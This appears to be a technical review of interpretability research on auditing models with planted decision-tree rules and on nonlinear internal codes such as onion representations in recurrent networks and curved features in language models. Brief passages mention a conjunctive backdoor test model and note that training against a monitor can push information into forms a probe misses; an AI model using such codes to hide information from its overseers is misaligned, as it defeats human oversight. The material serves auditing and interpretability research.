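| Information added to the ten answers | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
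| Gradient | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Prefilling | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Vote among sampled trees | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

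Reading the models' explanations of themselves was the most effective method when those explanations were true, but it did slightly worse than using the ten answers alone when they were false. The gradient methods helped in all three groups, while the other white-box tools made little or no difference.

RelP's advantage looks smaller when compared with the tree vote, which uses the fact that the rule is a tree but not the model's internals. RelP beat it by about three points in two groups and by 0.2 points in the third, well within the margin of error. An auditor who knows the rule's form could therefore get much of the same benefit without access to the activations.

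Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy is at most

√(I / 2),

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about a new answer beyond what the ten cases, any explanation and the new case already give. A yes/no answer holds at most 0.69 nats, and 0.005 is enough to allow a gain of five points. The limit therefore rules out very little unless the tool adds almost nothing. Extra information can't hurt a perfect predictor, but it can hurt a real one. With circuit tracing, whose graphs ran to as many as 200,000 tokens, the auditor averaged slightly worse than with no tool in two of the three groups.

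At depth 4, every method scored close to 60%, partly because there were too few examples. A depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, and ten random cases cover only 7.6 of them on average. Suppose an auditor knew all the attributes and thresholds, copied the answers for the leaves it had seen, and guessed the rest. If the leaves were equally common, it would score about 97% at depth 2, 87% at depth 3 and 74% at depth 4. RelP fell short of these scores by about 7, 16 and 13 points. Even simple rules could have done better at depth 4. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the best one-attribute rule, chosen with all 100 answers in view, averaged 70.5% on the car models.

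The auditor improved much more at naming the relevant attributes than at predicting answers. At depth 4 without explanations, RelP raised F1 for the attributes from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose by only 3.6 points. One depth-3 model's answer depended on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, which had the three highest average attribution scores. GPT-5.1 still left out horsepower and wrote "buy if it is white and has front-wheel drive", which was right 75% of the time. Its prompt included an instruction to start with a simple rule.

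### Why gradients did better

Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score the importance of every two-valued attribute in the car scenario, then measured what explained the differences between scores. Whether the rule used the attribute explained about 56% of the variation for RelP and 19% for the plain gradient, but no more than 2.3% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which attribute was being scored, which explained 47% of the variation, so they would look much the same whichever rule the model had learned.

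For sparse autoencoders, the researchers counted how many active latents had descriptions mentioning an attribute, and also tried weighting each latent by its strength. Neither score identified the attributes in the rule, with average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.51. Both scores rely on the descriptions, so an unhelpful description could hide a useful latent. The autoencoders had also been trained on the original Gemma. According to the recap of *Pando*, the researchers did not retrain them because of cost and to keep the comparison fair.

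Gradients have an advantage on XOR rules. If y is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, then

y = a + b − 2ab,

and its slope with respect to b is 1 − 2a. The slope is +1 when a is 0 and −1 when a is 1, so its average is zero. The gradient tool adds up the sizes of slopes, which can't cancel. But this removes the sign, so the auditor learns that price matters without learning whether a low price favours buying.

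A gradient also describes a model's behaviour only near one case. One model's rule was to buy a car if its fuel economy was at most 32 miles per gallon. For a car the model rejected, fuel economy had the highest score, at 43.1 against 17.0 for horsepower. For two cars it accepted, fuel economy ranked fourth or lower. An auditor who saw only those two cases would have missed its importance, but its average score over all ten cases was the highest, at 20.7 against 9.8 for horsepower.

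The recap's author trusts the negative results more than the positive ones because each attribute in Pando has its own words in the input. This lets the gradient tool add up the scores for each attribute, but a condition such as "the user seems to be testing me" might not correspond to any particular words.

The researchers also had a coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve the auditor. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, the best version reached 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP. The agent tried probing classifiers but discarded them because they lowered accuracy, and there were only ten labelled cases per model to train them on.

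### The same rules after different training

Fine-tuning on a single task can damage a model's other abilities, which might affect the tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested this on the 80 car models without explanations. For each one, they planted the same rule in the original Gemma using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each training pair more likely relative to the rejected one and penalises drift from the starting model. Every retrained model had to be at least 95% accurate on its rule.

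The researchers used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, as one of several checks on how normal the models were. On average, the original Pando models scored about 86% as high as Gemma, and the retrained ones about 94%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen less in the original models and partly recovered in the retrained ones.

The researchers then ran each of nine Pando methods five times on both versions of each model, including the two baselines without a tool. The repeats were necessary because the auditor's conclusions varied widely between runs. On one depth-3 model, five runs with RelP produced several different rules, with accuracies from 47% to 87%.

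After retraining, auditors using the logit lens improved most at recovering the rules of models that had regained the most general ability. Changes in four measures of normality explained a further 25% of the variation in this improvement after accounting for tree depth. Larger gains on MMLU and on MT-Bench were each associated with larger gains in rule recovery. For an auditor without a tool, the same measures explained only 1% of the variation, which is reassuring because that auditor sees only the model's answers, and these follow the same rule before and after retraining.

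The result is still a correlation, and Wang, Bau and Wallace describe it as one. Thirteen of the 20 depth-4 models needed their own training settings to learn the rule, and those settings could have affected both general ability and the readout. The pattern also doesn't hold for every tool. For RelP, larger gains on MT-Bench were associated with smaller gains in rule recovery, although RelP's overall result was not statistically significant after correction for testing nine methods.

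Comparing different models without looking at the change within each one would have been misleading. Models with better general abilities were easier to audit even for the auditor that had no tool and couldn't benefit from those abilities. The researchers traced this to the rules, since a rule that mostly depends on one attribute is easier to guess and does less damage to a model's general abilities when the model learns it.

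For example, one depth-3 model had a rule that used brand, seats and price, and it usually rejected BMWs. On the six rejected BMWs among its ten cases, brand names appeared in the logit lens's top ten tokens 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. On the two BMWs it accepted, they appeared 21 times in the top 50 before retraining and not at all after. The auditor's rule used only price in four of five runs before retraining, and combined brand and price in four of five after.

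The name "BMW" seemed to show up in the readout only when the model rejected a BMW. But the ten cases included no rejected Toyota, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the name reflects the brand and decision together or shows up with every rejection.

### A conjunctive rule and a conjunctive code

A conjunctive rule describes how a model's answers depend on its inputs, while a conjunctive code describes how a layer stores a feature, and either can occur without the other. In BlueDot's puzzle, whether a text mentions a country is a simple property, but the network stores it as an XOR. A model that buys a car only if it is both cheap and electric follows a conjunctive rule, but it can store its decision along a single direction as soon as it has computed it. By the last layer, the yes/no decision has to be linearly readable, like any choice between two tokens.

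The distinction also applies to *Conjunctive backdoor*, a test model based on Gemma 2 2B and published on Hugging Face. Its behaviour is conjunctive because the backdoor triggers only when all of its conditions are met, but that alone doesn't determine how the model's activations represent the trigger.

An XOR rule could produce a conjunctive code without anyone planning it. For example, if the rule is to buy used cars when they are cheap and new cars when they are expensive, any two of condition, price and decision determine the third. By the last input token, the model might encode condition and decision along their own directions but no longer have a separate direction for price. A linear probe for cheapness would then have an AUC of 0.5, while separate probes on used cars and on new cars would both succeed, with opposite signs. The rule about cheap electric cars can't produce this code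 for price. The answer is no for every petrol car, so the decision doesn't reveal a petrol car's price.

No one appears to have measured whether the Pando models contain such a code. Zhong and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their models encode decision trees, but their repository describes the models as "planted decision-tree circuits", which goes further than their evidence. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared token lists and rule-recovery accuracy, neither of which shows the form of any such code.

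The models are public, so anyone could run the test. An investigator would choose depth-2 models with XOR rules, write balanced sets of descriptions, and fit linear probes at the last token of every layer. The probes would be fitted first on all cases, then separately for each value of the other attribute. If their signs reversed between those values, that would point to a conjunctive code. A quadratic probe for the decision would be less informative, because it can multiply two linearly encoded attributes and so compute the decision at a layer where the model has not yet done so. The investigator would also have to edit the suspected code and check that the model's answer changes as the rule predicts.

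## Nonlinear codes that training produces unaided

Results from a test model with a planted code apply to ordinary models only if ordinary training produces something similar. The clearest natural case is in small recurrent networks, which store all their information about a sequence in a single vector, the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks only to repeat short sequences. The smallest ones stored each token at its own scale. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network recovers the tokens by peeling off one layer at a time.

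### How a gate creates an onion

Each network read one to nine random symbols from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to output the symbols in the same order. It received each output as its next input. The training objective did not specify how the network should store the symbols.

The networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state h at each step t by

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t,

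where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector u_t is new content, computed from the current token and the previous state. The gate z_t has entries between 0 and 1, which set how much of each old entry the new content replaces.

In the final state, the content from token j has the weight z_j(1 − z_{j+1})…(1 − z_L), where z_j is the gate's value at token j and L is the length of the sequence. If the gate stayed constant, the newest token would have the largest weight, because every update shrinks what came before. In networks with 64 units, however, all the gates closed gradually together. For example, gate values of 1, 0.29 and 0.10 for three successive tokens give final weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, so each token has about 0.4 times the weight of the one before.

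Leaving aside the common factor and the influence of the old state on u_t, the stored sequence is a sum of scaled token vectors:

h = e(i₁) + γe(i₂) + γ²e(i₃) + …

Here e(i) is a fixed vector for symbol i, and γ is the ratio between neighbouring scales. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this kind with γ = 0.4. An even smaller example has four symbols in two dimensions: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1). The sequence "bab" becomes

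h = (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 1.16).

To decode the state, the network finds the symbol whose vector has the largest dot product with it, outputs that symbol and subtracts its vector from the state at the current scale.

| Output step | State | Best match | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1.16) | b | 1 × (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.16) | a | 0.4 × (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0.16) | b | 0.16 × (0, 1) |

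This always works when γ is below 0.5, because the scales of all later tokens then add up to less than the current token's scale. The network needs its own output as input to determine which vector to subtract.

A linear readout of the unpeeled state gets worse with each later position. In this example, over random three-symbol sequences, the score along a's direction predicts whether the first token is a with an AUC of 0.997. The AUC falls to 0.69 for the second token and 0.58 for the third.

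The onion therefore differs from the four-point code, in which no linear score does better than chance. Changing the second token from a to b adds the same vector, 0.4 × (b − a), whatever the other tokens are. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the tokens are linearly represented but not linearly readable. Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode every concept as a direction. It is a counterexample if each position must have its own directions, but not if a linear code only has to be a sum of fixed vectors.

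### Edits at different widths

To test what the networks used, the researchers froze them and learned two kinds of edit to the final state. The linear edits used a separate learned subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. The scale-based edit added the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled by a learned function of position with a separate decay rate for each entry of the state. An edit succeeded if the network then output the altered sequence.

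The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five networks of each width. The last three rows show how often probes decode the final state without using the network.

| | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear edit, pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scale-based edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
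| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Small neural-network probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe that peels off tokens | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The probe scores appear to count only sequences recovered in full, since a probe that read only the first token would otherwise score well above 1%. So the linear probe could have recovered some early tokens in the narrow networks. But the ordinary nonlinear probe did hardly any better, whereas a quadratic probe was enough to decode the fold in BlueDot's puzzle. An auditor who ran both standard probes on a 48-unit network would conclude that it no longer stored most of the sequence, although it repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

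In wide networks, the gates close sharply, a few at a time, which gives each position its own part of the state. Csordás and colleagues suggest that an edit with many different decay rates can imitate this pattern well enough to work, so the 94% for scale-based edits at 1,024 units doesn't show that wide networks use onions. The stronger evidence for the onion comes from the narrow networks, where the linear edits fail and the scale-based edit succeeds.

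There are 30 possible symbols at each of nine positions, or 270 combinations (the paper gives 300). A network with 64 units is too narrow to give each combination a direction at right angles to the rest. The onion needs only 30 directions, one for each symbol, which it reuses at every scale.

But a narrow network doesn't have to use an onion. The researchers also trained 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs as input. These solved the task perfectly, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, and linear edits on pairs of tokens succeeded 95% of the time, so the same method can find linear codes at this width. Without feedback, the network can't peel off tokens and must fit them in some other way. Networks with 48 units and no feedback did the task less well.

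An even narrower network can also have a linear code if it has less to store. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) includes experiments on simple recurrent networks with 32 units, trained on sequences governed by five independent hidden factors. Linear regression recovered all five factors. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, so these networks had spare capacity.

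### Onions beyond the repeat task

Random symbols are an unusual thing to memorise, so a follow-up by Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, used English words. They studied a network that others had trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as strings of phonemes (speech sounds). The network is an LSTM, a gated recurrent network similar to a GRU, with 128 units.

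The researchers measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change shrank with position, as in an onion code, but its direction also turned, so that the same phoneme at distant positions produced almost perpendicular changes. They therefore compared an edit that only scales the phoneme's vector with one that also rotates it by an angle proportional to the phoneme's position, which they call a spiral. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended word.

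| Edit | Target is a real word | Target is an altered word |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Subspaces covering two positions each | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Scale only | 90.1 | 63.1 |
| Scale and rotation | 92.7 | 72.3 |

The spiral's advantage came mostly from positions after the third, where the scales are small and similar. If the rotation between neighbouring positions reached a right angle, each position would have its own directions and the code would be close to an ordinary linear one. The onion and linear codes may therefore be two ends of a range, with the spiral in between. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle grows with network size, which they couldn't do with a single trained model.

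They also found that responses in human auditory cortex change less from one phoneme to the next as a word goes on. This fits either kind of code, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the size of the change to track position.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, but they tested neither, and there still seems to be no published test. State-space models are more likely to have such codes, since they also have to compress the past into a state of fixed size. A transformer can attend to each earlier token directly, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Onion codes also suit only tasks that retrieve items in order, because the network has to remove the larger layers first.

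Numerical precision is a further limit. With γ = 0.4, the ninth token would enter at a scale of about 0.0007, which is too small to change a number near 1 in the 16-bit format the researchers tried. The networks still learned the code in that format, possibly because many entries of the state hold redundant versions of it.

### Days of the week on a circle

Language models contain curved structures that nobody planted. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered the latents of sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months, in order around a circle. "Not linear" in the title means that the feature needs more than one dimension, but it still lies in a flat subspace, as they explain in a footnote.

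A linear probe can detect a single day, such as Monday, on the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the score along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the rest, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Monday. A scattered group of days, such as "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", is harder to separate within the plane of the circle, where difference-in-means gives an AUC of only 0.67. But seven points can span six dimensions, and if they do, a linear probe on the whole layer can separate any group of days from the others.

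The circle of weekdays may not be a continuous code. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around it in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the context-dependent shift shared by all seven days.

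One of their results looks more like a planted magnitude code. As prompts changed from naming one day firmly to splitting the chances evenly between two, activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre but stayed near the direction of one of the two days. Distance from the centre therefore reflects how definite the day is, much as distance indicated sentiment in one solver's planted ring. If all seven days were equally common, the definite and uncertain prompts would both average to the centre, and no linear predictor restricted to that plane could tell them apart. But words such as "always" and "sometimes" very likely produce a linear difference elsewhere in the activation. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether later layers use the distance.

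It is also unclear how much models use the circle itself. Engels and colleagues edited the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that both models use it for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. But Gupta and colleagues cite more recent work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

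### Counting characters on a curve

The best-understood natural curve represents the number of characters so far in a line of text. To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model must estimate whether the next word still fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Its average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

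A linear probe reads this count very well. After layer 1, linear regression has an R² of 0.985 (1 would be a perfect fit). The curvature also helps linear tools pick out single values. If the counts lay on a straight line, no threshold could isolate a count of 42. But if the activation also contains the square of the count t, the linear score 84t − t² is highest exactly at t = 42, so a threshold on that score can isolate it. The curve spreads apart values that a linear probe needs to separate, unlike a planted fold, which brings them together.

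The curve also helps the model compare two counts. If the current count and the line width each lay on a single axis, the dot product in an attention head would grow with both and wouldn't peak where they match. On a curve in several dimensions, the head can rotate one set of vectors so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product then peaks just before the end of the line. One such head can't distinguish five remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

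Near the output, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word almost at right angles to each other, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits on the line from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

Causal checks support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly hurt line-break prediction, and substituting in the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The evidence for a related helix in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) is weaker. Removing the helix at layer 5 had little effect for line widths within the normal range and raised the error only for wider lines. One of the helix's three coordinates is the count itself, so a linear probe would almost certainly detect it.

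Gurnee and colleagues had trouble with probes at first, which they attribute to probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. A probe can therefore score low because the auditor chose the wrong variable, even when the code is easy to read.

### The argument that transformers must use linear codes

These examples fit a more general claim by Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They argue that the architecture of transformers, and not only the way they learn, forces features into linear form. Their argument has five premises:

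1. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
2. Attention heads copy information between positions with a fixed matrix, and another fixed matrix converts the final activation into scores for the next token.
3. The same weights apply at every position and in every context.
4. The score of each token is a weighted sum of the final activation.
5. The features that matter are "communicable", which means that they occur in several contexts and that a weighted sum of the output of one of these matrices gives their value.

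Suppose that w · h = g(f) in every context, where h is the activation, f is the feature's value, w is a fixed vector and g is some function. Two contexts with the same value of f have the same w · h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about f lies in the same subspace in every context.

The theorem's conclusion rests mostly on the fifth premise, which assumes that the feature is linearly readable. The theorem therefore can't show that a network must make it so. It doesn't apply to feature B in the four-point code, which isn't communicable in this sense. The definition also needs to exclude constant g, because otherwise every feature would qualify with w = 0. The proof doesn't rule out a second, nonlinear copy of f either, because it treats everything orthogonal to w as irrelevant to f by definition.

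The second premise is true, but a linear component can pass on a code without decoding it. An attention head that copies x also copies B, still folded, and a later MLP can recover B. Attention scores are another exception because they multiply two activations. Saurez and colleagues accept that features used this way may not follow their rule.

Researchers trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with an MLP. In one run, the MLP read the answer from the activations with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe reached only about 20%. In other runs, the network found a circular code that a linear probe could read. A linear output step therefore seems to affect whether the layer just before it uses a linear code. But in an ordinary transformer, MLPs read nearly every earlier layer, so the result also suggests that those layers don't have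 to use linear codes.

They also tested readouts on eight classification tasks in four language models, and many worked well. Every readout was linear or used the latents of sparse autoencoders, so the results can show that linear codes are common but not that other codes are absent.

The onion networks are a further reason for doubt. They are not transformers, but their output step is also linear, and it constrains only how the next token is stored. That token is the largest layer of the onion, so it is the easiest to read. The network can store the remaining tokens in a form that no linear probe reads well.

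A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Any component can read a linear feature directly, but reading a folded feature takes extra units and usually an extra layer. Training should therefore favour linear codes for features that many parts of the model use, unless something else outweighs this disadvantage. Limited width can outweigh it, as in the onion networks. Training against a monitor can also produce nonlinear codes, because a network penalised for what one kind of readout detects may keep the information in another form.

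### Planted and natural codes side by side

The table compares two planted codes from small classifiers with three natural ones.

| Code | Pressure from limited width | Leftover linear copy | Use by later layers | Unfolding in adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle's country feature | None apparent | None at the folded layer | Yes | Yes, in the next layer |
| Country on a planted sphere | None, the builder chose three channels | Weak | Yes, after training on edits | Yes, trained to do so |
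| Onion in narrow GRUs | Strong | Very little | Yes, during output | No, it unfolds over output steps |
| Weekday circle | Not shown | The code itself is readable | Disputed | Not needed |
| Character-count curve | Moderate | The code itself is readable | Yes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not needed to read the count |

Planted codes are least realistic in how much room they have. The onion packs 270 combinations into 48 or 64 units, while the planted classifiers store one yes/no feature in a layer with room to spare. Other features therefore interfere little when a tool is tested on these classifiers, and its success may not carry over to a crowded layer. A builder could make the test harder by narrowing the layer until the network begins to lose accuracy.

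A planted model with a leftover linear copy may be more typical of language models, but it can't test whether a tool reads nonlinear codes. Such copies were hard to remove from the sphere and the ring, and the natural structures in language models are already linearly readable. The onion has almost no linear copy, probably because a network short of space can't store the sequence twice.

Showing that a network uses a code is easiest when the information has only one route to the output, as in the onion networks and the puzzle's classifier. A language model has many routes, so removing one structure may change little because another does the same job. This could explain why removing the counting helix had a weak effect. A causal check that gives a clear result on a planted classifier may therefore give an ambiguous one on a language model, even when the model uses the code.

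Probing the neighbouring layers would have been enough in the puzzle's network, but a narrow single-layer GRU has none, so an auditor should look across output steps instead. Each token becomes linearly readable only when the network is about to output it, but an auditor who followed the network through its whole output would recover the sequence with linear tools alone.
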